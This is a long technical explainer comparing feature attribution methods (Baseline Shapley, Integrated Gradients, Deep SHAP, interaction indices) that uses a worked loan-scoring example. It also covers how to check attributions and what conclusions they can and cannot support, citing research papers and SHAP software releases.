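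*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two methods give the same attributions when a model is a sum of smooth single-feature effects and products of different features. The loan model 40I + 20IE has this form, so IG from the baseline (0, 0, 0) also gives 50, 10 and 0. The methods differ for x₁·x₂². With a baseline of zeros and an explicand of ones, BShap gives ½ to each feature, while IG gives ⅓ to x₁ and ⅔ to x₂.

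IG depends on the model's output at points between the baseline and the explicand, even when those points aren't meaningful inputs. The tree version of the loan model scores every applicant as the formula does, but its output is flat between sudden jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero away from the jumps, so IG computed from it gives every feature zero and leaves all 60 points unexplained. Stiller and colleagues note the same failure for networks whose predictions have passed through a threshold.

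Feng and colleagues also trained networks on 10,000 simulated rows from each of two functions and compared the methods on 100 explicands. They judged the differences "not excessively big" and recommended BShap for tabular data, mainly because it also works for tree models. The case for IG is stronger for images, because with a black baseline every input on its path is a darker version of the original picture, while BShap runs the network on pictures with some pixels blacked out.

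### Why the maps look noisy

IG's results for images, usually shown as coloured maps, often look speckled. In *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) describe strongly positive attributions next to strongly negative ones, even in nearly uniform parts of the image. Researchers mostly explain this by the gradients, which can fluctuate rapidly between almost identical images. Averaging the gradients along the line removes only some of this noise.

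*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that IG is stable under small changes to the input if the gradient changes smoothly. The speckled maps don't contradict this, because many networks contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and have a gradient that jumps at zero. Even in a smooth network, the gradient can change so fast that the guarantee has little practical value.

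Some remedies change the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the straight-line path adds fine detail too early, before the broad shapes that give the picture its meaning, and proposes a path that adds those shapes first.

Other remedies change the weights. IG weights every gradient on the line equally, while *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) gives less weight to some, especially those near the baseline. The paper treats the fluctuations as random noise and shows that the variance of an attribution is proportional to the average squared weight. Under IG every weight is 1, so the variance can fall below IG's only if the average weight is below 1. For a linear model, this shrinks every attribution in the same proportion, so part of the noise reduction comes from making the attributions smaller.

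*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) divides each small change in the output along the line from the baseline to the input among all the features. Feature i's share is proportional to exp(gᵢ²/τ), where gᵢ is its gradient, and raising the setting τ makes the shares more equal. Across eleven networks, the paper reports attributions about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method and about 24% better at locating the object in the picture. The method's average lead was only 0.44% on tests of whether the highest-ranked pixels matter most to the network.

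The method is more stable, but it gives credit even to features with no gradient, because exp(0) is 1. If a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, with a baseline of zeros and an explicand of ones, x₂ gets 42% of the credit at τ = 3. Myana and colleagues found this setting effective for several networks. The method therefore violates the dummy axiom, which IG and BShap satisfy. Stability alone isn't a good enough reason to use a method, since giving every pixel an equal share would also be very stable.

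Schut and colleagues instead look for a compromise between IG and BShap that keeps the axioms the two share. Their method puts the features in a random order and changes them one block at a time, using IG within each block. Blocks of one feature give BShap, and a single block containing all the features gives IG. They prove that the method satisfies eight axioms for any block size, including efficiency, dummy, linearity and symmetry, although an estimate from a limited number of orders may violate some of them.

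Processing pixel values in large blocks makes BShap-like attributions for images fast enough to be practical. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and going through one ordering of them took 696 seconds on ResNet50, a standard image classifier. With the ordering divided into eight blocks, it took 0.23 seconds. On small pictures of clothing, where 10,000 full orderings could be run for comparison, using eight blocks gave attributions very close to BShap's.

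They tested the method by deleting pixels in order of attribution and averaging the probability that the network still gave to the original class. A lower score means that the highest-ranked pixels mattered more:

| Network | IG | Eight blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, clothing | 0.216 | 0.057 |
| ResNet50, photographs | 0.060 | 0.014 |
| Vision Transformer, photographs | 0.118 | 0.023 |

The test suits their method because it deletes a pixel by giving it the baseline's value, which is also how BShap treats an absent feature. The advantage can disappear when the attributions and the deletions use different baselines. For ResNet50, with a black baseline for the attributions and a white one for the deleted pixels, IG scored 0.080 and the block method scored 0.183.

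### Deep SHAP and the gradient explainer

Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP as a faster way to approximate SHAP values for neural networks. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's output for the input being explained with its output for a reference input. Deep SHAP computes Shapley values for each small component of the network and combines them, working backward from the output to the inputs.

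Suppose a network computes x₁·x₂·x₃ by multiplying x₁ and x₂ and then multiplying their product by x₃. Every feature is 1 in the explicand and 0 in the reference. The last multiplication has two inputs, x₃ and the intermediate product, and each gets an attribution of ½. Deep SHAP divides each attribution by the input's change to get a multiplier, which is ½ for the intermediate product. In the first multiplication, x₁ and x₂ also get ½ each. Deep SHAP multiplies these by the ½ passed back from the last multiplication, so x₁ and x₂ end up with ¼ each.

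Sundararajan and Najmi object that the result depends on how the network arranges the calculation:

| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SHAP, (x₁·x₂)·x₃ | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| Deep SHAP, x₁·(x₂·x₃) | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Deep SHAP, (x₁·x₃)·x₂ | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| BShap or IG, any arrangement | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

An engineer could double the credit Deep SHAP gives a feature by rewriting the network, without changing any of its outputs. The attributions would still add up to 1, so checking the total would not reveal the change. Path-dependent TreeSHAP has the same kind of fault, because its credit depends on the order of a tree's tests. Deep SHAP is therefore unsuitable for comparing two networks, or for checking whether a network treats two features alike.

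The package's gradient explainer avoids this problem by averaging IG over background rows, an approach called expected gradients. For each sample, it draws a row and a random point on the line from that row to the explicand. It computes the gradient at that point and multiplies it by the difference between the explicand and the row. With the loan formula and the four kinds of applicant as the background, the average approaches 27.5, 7.5 and 0, which are also the RBShap attributions because IG and BShap agree on that formula for every baseline. For models like the debt penalty, the gradient explainer and RBShap generally give different attributions, however many samples the user draws.

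With too few samples, the attributions may not add up to the right total. For the debts and a baseline of zeros, a single sample halfway along the line gives attributions of 135 and 27, which add up to 162 instead of 216. A wrong total is a useful sign that the explainer needs more samples, and the permutation explainer never gives that sign.

### Treating text as a game

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone explaining a model's answer can treat the tokens as players, or use larger units such as sentences, retrieved passages or steps of reasoning. They also have to choose what the set function measures, such as the probability that the model gives to its original answer, or how similar its new response is to the original.

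Removing a word is harder to define than removing an income value, because the rest of the text has to remain readable. In "The film was not good", deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "good" leaves a fragment. Replacing a word with a blank symbol keeps the other words in place, but if the symbol was rare in the training data, it may itself affect the model's output. A second language model could fill the gap with words that fit the context, which resembles Conditional Expectations Shapley (CES), but those words may repeat information the analyst meant to remove.

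IG doesn't delete tokens, but it still runs the model on artificial inputs. There is no halfway point between two words, so the path runs through embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and most points on it don't correspond to any word. The user adds up the attributions of each token's numbers to get one attribution per token. IG also requires the model's gradients, which companies that offer a model only as an online service don't usually provide.

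When the user can only submit shortened texts to a model, the running time depends heavily on which parts of the prompt are treated as players. If each token in a 1,000-token prompt is a player, ten cycles of the permutation explainer need 20,020 model runs, which take about five and a half hours at one second per run. If the prompt is instead divided into 20 passages and each passage is a player, the same ten cycles need 420 runs, or seven minutes. If the service returns only text, the user must also estimate each probability from repeated responses. With a hundred responses, the typical error is 5 percentage points when the true probability is 50%, and the Shapley formula then uses differences between these noisy estimates.

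Training a network to produce explanations can reduce the computation needed to explain many inputs. Stiller and colleagues describe FastSHAP, which learns from many inputs and coalitions and then returns all the attributions for a new input in one pass. It requires inputs with a fixed layout, so it suits tables better than texts of varying length.

Reasoning steps create a further problem, because later steps often repeat the results of earlier ones. Suppose a model has to add 5 apples to 3 boxes of 4. It writes "3 × 4 = 12", then "12 + 5 = 17", and answers 17. An analyst deletes steps and measures the probability of 17, which might be 40% with neither step, 60% with only the first, 98% with only the second and 99% with both. The Shapley values are 10.5 percentage points for the multiplication and 48.5 for the addition. The multiplication gets little credit because the 12 also appears in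 the addition, even if the model needed the first step to write the second.

Deleting the multiplication may give quite different results depending on whether the analyst keeps the later text fixed or lets the model rewrite it. Keeping it fixed measures how the final answer depends on the written text. Letting the model rewrite it also includes the effect of each step on the next. The first is like changing an entry on a loan application, and the second is like changing the applicant's circumstances.

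### Interactions between parts of a text

Giving each passage a single score can hide how passages work together. Suppose a model has to name the city where Ada's husband was born. Passage A says that Ada married Ben. Passage B says that Ben was born in Lyon, and passage C repeats B. The model gives "Lyon" a probability of 5% with no passages or with A alone, 35% with B, C or both but without A, and 95% with A and at least one of the others.

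If the prompt contains only A and B, their Shapley values are 30 and 60 percentage points. Adding C, a duplicate of B, changes the values to 40 for A and 25 each for B and C. B, the passage that names the city, drops from first place to joint last, although its text and the model's answer are the same. Deleting one passage at a time would be even more misleading, since B and C would both get zero.

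Interaction indices extend the Shapley value by giving credit to groups of players as well as to individuals. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, give the example of latitude and longitude, which identify an exact location only when a model has both. For two players i and j and a set T of other players, the interaction is

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T)$$

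This is what the pair adds to T, minus what each adds separately. It is positive when the two complement each other and negative when they overlap. For B and C, it is −30 without A and −90 with A. The Shapley interaction index averages these values, giving each size of T equal weight, so the index for B and C is −60. For A and B, the values are 60 without C and 0 with C, so the index is 30.

In general, these pair values and the ordinary Shapley values don't add up to the total that needs explaining. With only A and B in the prompt, they add up to 150 points instead of 90. With all three passages they do give 90, but only because the pair values of 30, 30 and −60 happen to cancel out. Several indices guarantee the right total in different ways. One, called k-SII, keeps the pair values and adjusts the credits of the single players. The Shapley–Taylor index puts more emphasis on the largest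 groups it includes. Möbius interactions cover groups of every size and give each group only what its smaller subgroups don't already explain. For the three passages, the credits in percentage points are:

| Passages | Shapley value | k-SII, up to pairs | Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | Möbius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 25 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 25 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| A and B | | 30 | 40 | 60 |
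| A and C | | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| B and C | | −60 | −50 | −30 |
| A, B and C | | | | −60 |
| Total | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

In every column that includes pairs, A complements the others, and B and C overlap. But the size of the overlap varies between 30 and 60 depending on the index, so anyone who reports an interaction needs to name the index. A fourth method, the Faithful Shapley index, uses a weighted regression to find the credits that best reproduce the set function, much as KernelSHAP does for single features. It gives the same numbers as k-SII in this example but not in general.

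Muschalik and colleagues' Python package, also called shapiq, computes these indices for language models, images and tables. The SHAP package offers only one index, for pairs of features in tree models. The number of token groups limits both packages on long texts, since 1,000 tokens form 499,500 pairs. To test estimation methods against exact answers, Muschalik and colleagues precomputed the set functions of games with up to 16 players. Each set function has up to 65,536 values.

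Interactions also explain why the choice of units affects the attributions. If the analyst treats B and C as a single passage, it gets 60 points and A gets 30. If B and C are separate passages, they get 50 points in total. The 10-point difference comes entirely from the −60 interaction among all three, which is split equally among the players. B and C receive two-thirds of it as separate players and half of it as a single player.

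Zheng (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, calls such a mismatch an attribution conflict and traces it to particular interactions, as in this example. Zheng extends the Shapley value to groups and proposes three measures of whether a group is a suitable unit, with tests on language, images and the game of Go. Treating a phrase such as "not good" as one player may work better than treating its two words as separate players, but someone has to decide that before computing the attributions.

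## Checking an attribution before using it

Coding errors, too little sampling and an unsuitable definition can all produce attributions that look plausible, and no single check detects all three. The quickest check is to add up the attributions.

### Do the attributions add up?

The attributions and the base value should add up to the model's output for the explicand. The package's tree explainer checks this by default with the `check_additivity` setting. According to SHAP's documentation, the check takes little time and can catch unforeseen errors, but it runs only when the user explains the model's raw output. Users who explain probabilities therefore have to check the sum themselves.

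A mismatch can occur even when the attributions are correct. The raw output of an XGBoost classifier is in log odds, so a total of −0.85 is correct for a borrower whose predicted probability of default is 0.30. The totals also won't match if someone sorts the table of predictions after computing the attributions, because each total is then compared with another borrower's prediction.

A matching total proves very little. All of these attributions for the loan applicant pass:

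| Attributions | Base value | Income | Job | Postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BShap from (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| RBShap | 25 | 27.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 60 |
| CES | 25 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 13.3 | 60 |
| All credit to the postcode | 25 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 60 |

The last row is nonsense, and the other three are for different questions. Sarpong and Commey call checking the total "trivial" for methods that satisfy efficiency as an axiom. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) computed 3,240 KernelSHAP explanations. Their totals were all correct to about 16 decimal places, which Patel notes "carries no information about stability".

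A stricter test for coding errors is to explain a model whose attributions are already known. The loan formula should give 27.5, 7.5 and 0 under RBShap when the background contains the four kinds of applicant in equal numbers. Another test is to add a column of random numbers that the model doesn't use and check that its attribution is exactly zero. Even if the code passes these tests, RBShap may still not suit the question.

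### Faults in the software

Such tests are worth running because SHAP itself has had bugs, according to its release notes. Version 0.47.1, from March 2025, corrected wrong attributions for missing data in tree models built with newer versions of scikit-learn. It also fixed two problems with the additivity check, so in earlier versions a failed check could be a false alarm. Version 0.51.0, from March 2026, fixed path-dependent attributions that came out as "not a number" with small backgrounds.

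Version 0.52.0 of the SHAP package, from May 2026, fixed two bugs in the GPU tree explainer. Missing values could follow a different branch in the explainer than in the XGBoost model, and the totals for models with more than two classes could be off by a constant.

Users will notice a NaN result, but if a missing value is sent down the wrong branch of a tree, the attributions still look ordinary. Adding them up can reveal the fault, but only for rows with missing values, so the test rows should include some. Explaining the same test rows again after every upgrade also helps.

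### Too few coalitions or too few background rows

Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, separate a SHAP user's choice of how many coalitions to evaluate from the choice of reference distribution. Sampling can cause an error in each part of the calculation, and the two errors need different tests.

You can measure the error from sampling coalitions by rerunning the explainer with the same background rows and a different random seed. Patel did this for a random forest that uses 12 features to predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000. KernelSHAP used 1,500 of the 4,096 coalitions and 40 background rows, and a rerun typically changed the credit for age by only 0.03 percentage points. When there are few enough features, evaluating every coalition removes this error.

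Reruns with the same rows can't reveal the error from having too few rows, because every run repeats it. But RBShap is an average over baselines, so the usual formula for the standard error of an average applies. Divide the standard deviation of the single-baseline attributions by the square root of the number of rows. In the loan example, income gets 50, 60, 0 or 0 points depending on the baseline, and these numbers have a standard deviation of 27.7. With 100 random rows, the standard error is 27.7 ÷ 10, or about 2.8 points:

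| | Average | Standard deviation | Standard error, 100 rows | Standard error, 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 27.5 | 27.7 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Job | 7.5 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Postcode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income minus job | 20 | 31.6 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

With 100 rows, the low end of the 100 to 1,000 that SHAP's developers recommend, income's attribution would fall between about 22 and 33 in 95% of samples. This is precise enough to rank income above the job, because the 20-point difference between them is more than six times its standard error. Even 1,000 rows would be too few to report income's attribution to the nearest point, because halving the error takes four times as many rows.

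The formula can understate the error when a rare kind of applicant matters a great deal. If only 1% of applicants are of that kind, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. The attributions in the sample would then vary too little, so the standard error would be too small.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured this error for a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 different backgrounds of each size and used each one to explain the predictions for the same 13,476 patients. By the formula, increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,000 should divide the variance of an attribution by ten. Across the model's 21 measurements, the variance fell by a factor of 5 to 23, with a median of about 13. The overall ranking of the measurements was more stable at the top and bottom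 than in the middle.

In real data, the leading features are often closer in credit than income and job are in the loan example. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each prediction five times with KernelSHAP, using 100 newly drawn background rows each time. One of their datasets has 9,000 test borrowers and only 10 features, so KernelSHAP could evaluate all 1,024 coalitions and the runs should differ only because of the background rows. For one neural network, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. The attributions changed little, so the leading feature probably differed because the top features had similar credits.

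The problem was much smaller on two other datasets, where the feature that usually ranked first did so in about 96% of runs. For several models of the 9,000 borrowers, explanations were less stable for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. Each run took about 24 hours, or 10 seconds per borrower, so a lender with a similar model could easily run the calculation five times for a disputed refusal.

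Attributions can also be consistent across runs and still be wrong. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background rows with a k-means summary, the results hardly changed from run to run. They then compared these results with explanations that used the full training data as the background. For a decision tree, the top three features differed by more than a reference level, derived from randomly perturbed rankings, in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% when they used random rows.

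### Trying another definition

Even a precise attribution may depend on a choice that the user could reasonably have made differently, so one check is to make the other choice and see whether the conclusion changes. In the loan example, income gets more credit than the job under BShap, RBShap and CES, so that conclusion is fairly safe. The claim that the postcode contributed nothing holds under BShap and RBShap but not CES, so anyone making it should say which definition they used.

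To investigate such disagreements, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both calculations explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. The next steps are to compare the set functions and baselines, and then to estimate the sampling error by rerunning each calculation with more samples. A difference is a real disagreement between the methods only if it remains after these checks. The disagreement over the postcode is explained by the difference in set functions.

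### Trying another encoding

The person who prepared the data may have rounded a feature, binned it or split it into several columns, which can change its attribution. Suppose a model adds one point per year of age, the applicant is 48, and the two background applicants are 30 and 52. The average background age is 41, so age gets +7. If a data engineer replaces each age with the midpoint of a 20-year bin, the applicant and the younger background applicant are both recorded as 40, and the older one as 60. The average background age is then 50, so the attribution for age changes from +7 to −10 even though the model's formula is the same.

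In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) used American census data to test how the representation of features affects SHAP explanations. Their main dataset has 46,144 people from Virginia, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained an XGBoost model on exact ages, then trained new models with age grouped into bins of equal width or bins containing equal numbers of people. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking of features by importance. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. Using coarser categories for race could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero.

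Because Hwang and colleagues retrained the model for each encoding, some of these changes may reflect real differences between the models. In one example, however, they kept the model fixed and grouped age into 12 equal-width bins. Age fell from first place to fifth for the person whose prediction they were explaining.

Patel kept the random forest fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three, five or ten bins. The typical change in the credit given to age ranged from 0.09 percentage points, with ten bins containing equal numbers of people, to 2.15 points, with three bins of equal width. These changes are 2.4 and 59 times as large as the typical change from rerunning KernelSHAP with a new seed. Yet the order of the features hardly changed, and the top three were typically the same. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people.

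The two studies' findings on rankings differ partly because they counted features differently. The 2025 study split each categorical feature into several columns and ranked the columns separately, so a feature could move through many more ranks than in Patel, which treated each original feature as one player. The 2025 study also reported the largest changes, while Patel reported medians over 120 people.

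Patel's ratios leave out the error from using 40 background rows, because rerunning KernelSHAP changed only the coalitions. That error is probably larger than the error from sampling coalitions, and including it would make the ratios smaller.

Comparing a change in an attribution with the change from a rerun is still a good habit. Patel also tested LIME, and in four of the six binnings its attribution for age changed no more than it did between two runs on unchanged data. Without the reruns, those changes would have looked like effects of the encoding.

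Patel also proves that, for KernelSHAP, binning a feature before it enters a fixed model is equivalent to explaining the original model with that feature rounded in both the person's data and the background rows. The attributions in the 48-year-old example are therefore correct for the inputs the model received, but it would be a mistake to present them as an explanation of the exact ages.

A model's owner can also make attributions look harmless, and these checks can't rule that out. Hwang, Bell and colleagues recommend that audits also examine how the owner prepared the data.

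### What to report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. They offer it as a proposal, without claiming that it is an agreed standard. Suppose the bank explains the loan applicant using RBShap and a random sample of 1,000 applicants, which happens to contain 250 of each kind. Its report could read:

| Item | Loan example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The score 40I + 20IE, in points; one applicant, who scores 60 |
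| Features | Income, job and postcode, each 0 or 1; signed credits with no grouping or rescaling |
| Reference | 1,000 random applicants with an average score of 25 |
| Set function | RBShap: absent features take their values from a background row |
| Coalitions | All 8 |
| Axioms | Efficiency, linearity and dummy hold for the model; symmetry can fail when features have different background distributions |
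| Approximation | No coalition error; standard errors of 0.9 for income, 0.3 for the job and 0 for the postcode; the random seed |
| Sanity check | Swapping the roles of income and job in the formula changes their credits from 27.5 and 7.5 to 7.5 and 27.5 |
| Faithfulness and stability | Replacing income with background values lowers the average score by 30, the job by 10 and the postcode by 0; a new sample would almost never change this order |
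| Known problems | Income and postcode always match, so some hybrids are impossible; CES would give 13.3, 8.3 and 13.3 |

The sanity check shows only that the attributions depend on the model. Sarpong and Commey describe such checks as necessary but not sufficient. The faithfulness test favours RBShap because both fill in missing values the same way. With CES's replacement values, removing income alone wouldn't lower the score, since the postcode would still reveal income.

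Sarpong and Commey's example of a completed checklist, for a credit-risk model, contains a mistake that the standard error would have prevented. It uses TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference rows from the training data and reports "no sampling error". The calculation is exact for those 1,000 rows, but another 1,000 would give somewhat different attributions. There would be no sampling error only if the 1,000 rows were the entire comparison group.

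The checklist leaves out the software version and the reason for choosing the reference. A lender should add the version so that others can check whether bugs fixed in later releases affected the attributions, and the reason so that the applicant can judge whether the comparison was fair.

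## What attributions let people conclude

An attribution can pass all of these checks and still support fewer conclusions than people draw from it. The bank's model, 40I + 20IE, gives the loan applicant a score of 60. From the baseline (0, 0, 0), BShap divides this into 50 points for income and 10 for a steady job. A simpler model, 50I + 10E, matches the bank's model on the applicant's score, the baseline's score and the attributions. If the applicant lost the job, the score would fall by 20 points under the bank's model and by 10 under the simpler one. The applicant can't tell from the attributions which drop to expect.

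In both models, losing the job lowers the score. But when features can take more than two values, even the direction of the change can be uncertain.

### Guessing how the model responds

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this uncertainty affects every attribution method that satisfies efficiency (which the paper calls completeness) and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

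The theorem concerns a user with two hypotheses about the model, for example that a small rise in income would raise the applicant's score or that it would lower the score. The user applies some rule to the attributions to choose between the hypotheses. A good rule should usually be right whichever hypothesis is true. Someone who ignores the attributions and guesses "raise" 70% of the time will be right 70% of the time if the first hypothesis is true and 30% if the second is, a total of 100%. According to the theorem, no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a higher total for rich enough classes of models.

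A small example shows why. Suppose a score depends only on income, the applicant earns $50,000, and half of the background rows earn $30,000 and half $70,000. Two models have the following scores, with straight lines in between:

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 0 | 40 |
| $50,000 (the applicant) | 30 | 30 |
| $70,000 | 40 | 0 |

Under both models, the applicant scores 30, the background average is 20 and income's attribution is +10. An extra $1,000 of income would raise the applicant's score by half a point under model A and lower it by 1.5 points under model B. A user who concludes from the +10 that more income would raise the score is therefore right about A but wrong about B. Choosing the answer at random doesn't solve this, because a user who answers "raise" with probability p is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p.

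The general proof relies on the same idea. Efficiency ties the attributions to the model's reference output, which depends on inputs far from the applicant. One can therefore give a model any behaviour near the applicant and adjust it elsewhere until the attributions are the same. This works only if the class of models allows such adjustments. Neural networks easily allow them, but linear models don't, because a linear model's slope is the same everywhere.

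For a linear model, anyone who knows how far a feature's value is above or below its mean can work out the feature's coefficient from its RBShap credit. The sign of the credit alone doesn't show whether the coefficient is positive or negative. For example, an applicant with below-average debts gets positive credit for them, although larger debts would lower the score.

SHAP and IG both have the two properties, and the theorem is about what users can't infer as a result. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proving that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties together, which is a different claim.

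The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. A defender of SHAP could fairly argue that a credit model trained on real data is unlikely to resemble model B, and a user who knows more about the model can often do better than guess. But Bilodeau and colleagues note that researchers have already seen many cases in which interpretability methods failed in practice.

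Another reply is that the attributions in the example are correct. The applicant scores 10 points more than the average background row under both models, and income is the only possible reason. The mistake is to treat an explanation of that difference as a prediction of what a small change would do. People who read attributions as advice make this mistake whenever they assume that the applicant should reduce a feature with negative credit.

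Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model. To find out how much losing the job would lower the score, the bank can change E from 1 to 0 and rerun the model. The score falls by 20 points, from 60 to 40. None of the attributions for the job (10 under BShap, 7.5 under RBShap and 8.3 under CES) equals this number. To find out whether every raise of up to $5,000 would help, the bank can run the model on many incomes in that range.

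Direct tests require access to the model, which a refused applicant doesn't have. They also measure only the effect of changing an entry on the form, whereas someone who loses a job may lose income too.

### How much an explanation narrows down the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked more broadly what an explanation adds for someone who has already seen the prediction. They start with every model the user considers possible, such as all decision trees. The prediction rules out the trees that give a different output for the explicand, and the explanation rules out those that would have received a different explanation.

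Under one definition, an explanation is informative only if the models consistent with both the prediction and the explanation are less complex as a group than those consistent with the prediction alone. The measure of complexity is Rademacher complexity, which is high if some function in the group can closely fit almost any set of random labels. By this standard, SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. For linear models and generalised additive models (sums of a separate function for each feature), earlier results show that SHAP recovers the parts of the model.

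This result weakens one of the main reasons people use the tree explainer, which is its speed on large trees. The software can compute exact attributions for a deep tree, but they may do little to narrow down which tree produced them. The positive result for shallow trees doesn't automatically extend to boosted models, because an ensemble adds up many shallow trees and the sum can be as complicated as a single, much deeper tree.

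Under RBShap, a feature that the model ignores always gets exactly zero, so any non-zero credit for the postcode, if computed exactly, proves that the model uses it. An auditor looking for a forbidden feature then has their answer, even if the models consistent with the attributions are still complex enough to fit random labels. Günther and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that current explanations of single predictions are "meaningless" unless the developer also vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's local stability.

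The auditor can't conclude from a zero attribution that the model ignores a feature, because a feature that the model uses can also get zero. Under CES, a nonzero attribution doesn't show that the model uses the feature either, because CES can give credit to unused features.

They also suggest ways to make explanations informative. A developer could disclose a property of the model, such as how quickly its output can change, or provide an explanation that holds throughout a region around the explicand. In the income example, a guarantee that the score never falls as income rises would rule out model B, so the applicant would have an answer without needing the attribution.

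Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives some people affected by automated decisions a right to an explanation. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods would be appropriate for this purpose without additional information. That is their reading of the law, but the mathematical point matters for any rule that relies on people contesting decisions. An applicant who receives only a prediction and its attributions may be unable to tell a correct description of the model from a wrong one.

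### Shares that match no actual effect

In an older critique, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argued that Shapley-based explanations don't generally serve their purpose. They said that the Shapley value's mathematical properties may not match what people want from an explanation, and that the results fall short of established accounts of what people expect from explanations.

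In the loan model, a steady job adds 20 points for an applicant with a high income and nothing for anyone else. BShap gives the job 10 points, an average that doesn't match the job's effect for any applicant. In a cooperative game, such an average makes sense as a payment, because a player can really receive 10. Features receive no payment, so the reader has to find some other meaning for the number. A low-income applicant who heard that a steady job contributed 10 points might expect to gain 10 points by finding one, but would gain none.

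One remedy is to report interactions. For the bank's model, k-SII credits 40 points to income alone, none to the job alone and 20 to the two together. For the simpler model, 50I + 10E, it credits 50, 10 and 0. These values make it easy to distinguish the two models from the start of this section, and they show the low-income applicant that the job helps only alongside a high income. However, the explanation is longer, and its length grows quickly with the number of features.

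Another reply is to claim less for the attributions. Kumar and colleagues accept their use in tightly constrained settings where they have a clear interpretation. This arguably covers a lender that states its reference applicant and says only how it divided the difference in scores. It doesn't cover one that publishes a chart labelled "feature importance", because readers can't tell what the number is an average of.

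### When an irrelevant feature gets more credit

A third line of criticism tests attributions against formal logic. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, look for the smallest sets of feature values that guarantee a prediction whatever the other features are. They call a feature relevant if it is in at least one of these sets and irrelevant otherwise. For the loan applicant, a high income and a steady job together guarantee the score of 60, but neither does alone, so both are relevant. The postcode is irrelevant.

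Huang and Marques-Silva's set function follows Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 rule, which treats all values of the absent features as equally likely. One of their examples is a classifier with four yes-or-no features that outputs 0 for the input (0, 0, 1, 1). The first and second values together guarantee this output, and so do the second and fourth. The third feature is in neither set, so it is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 1/12, while the relevant fourth feature gets 0. They prove that classifiers with faults of this kind exist for any number of features above two or three.

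Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, found the same problem with BShap, in an example small enough to work by hand. The model outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1, and otherwise outputs 2x₂. The explicand is (1, 1), whose output is 1, and the baseline is (0, 0). The table gives BShap's set function and the replacement that they propose:

| Features present | Input to the model | BShap: the output | Revised: 1 if the prediction is guaranteed |
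|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| both | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

If x₁ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and if it comes second, it lowers the output from 2 to 1. Its attribution is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0. If x₂ comes first, it adds 2, and if it comes second, it adds nothing, so its attribution is 1. All the credit therefore goes to x₂, although x₁ = 1 guarantees the prediction and x₂ is irrelevant.

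BShap's attributions are correct in its own terms. They explain how the output got from the baseline's 0 to the explicand's 1, and x₂ does change the output when x₁ is absent. The zero for x₁ comes from two marginal contributions, 1 and −1, that cancel out, and a user who looks at them separately will notice that x₁ matters. The example does refute the common reading that a Shapley value of zero indicates no contribution, a reading Létoffé and colleagues trace to Štrumbelj and Kononenko.

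Létoffé and colleagues blame the set function, not the Shapley formula. Their revised set function, in the last column of the table, is 1 if the present features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. Adding x₁ always moves it from 0 to 1 and adding x₂ never changes it, so the revised scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. They prove that a feature's revised score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

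However, the revised scores leave out much of what people use attributions for. They are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. They also don't measure the size of its effect. The loan applicant's income and job each get ½ because the exact score of 60 requires both, although losing the high income would lower the score three times as much as losing the job.

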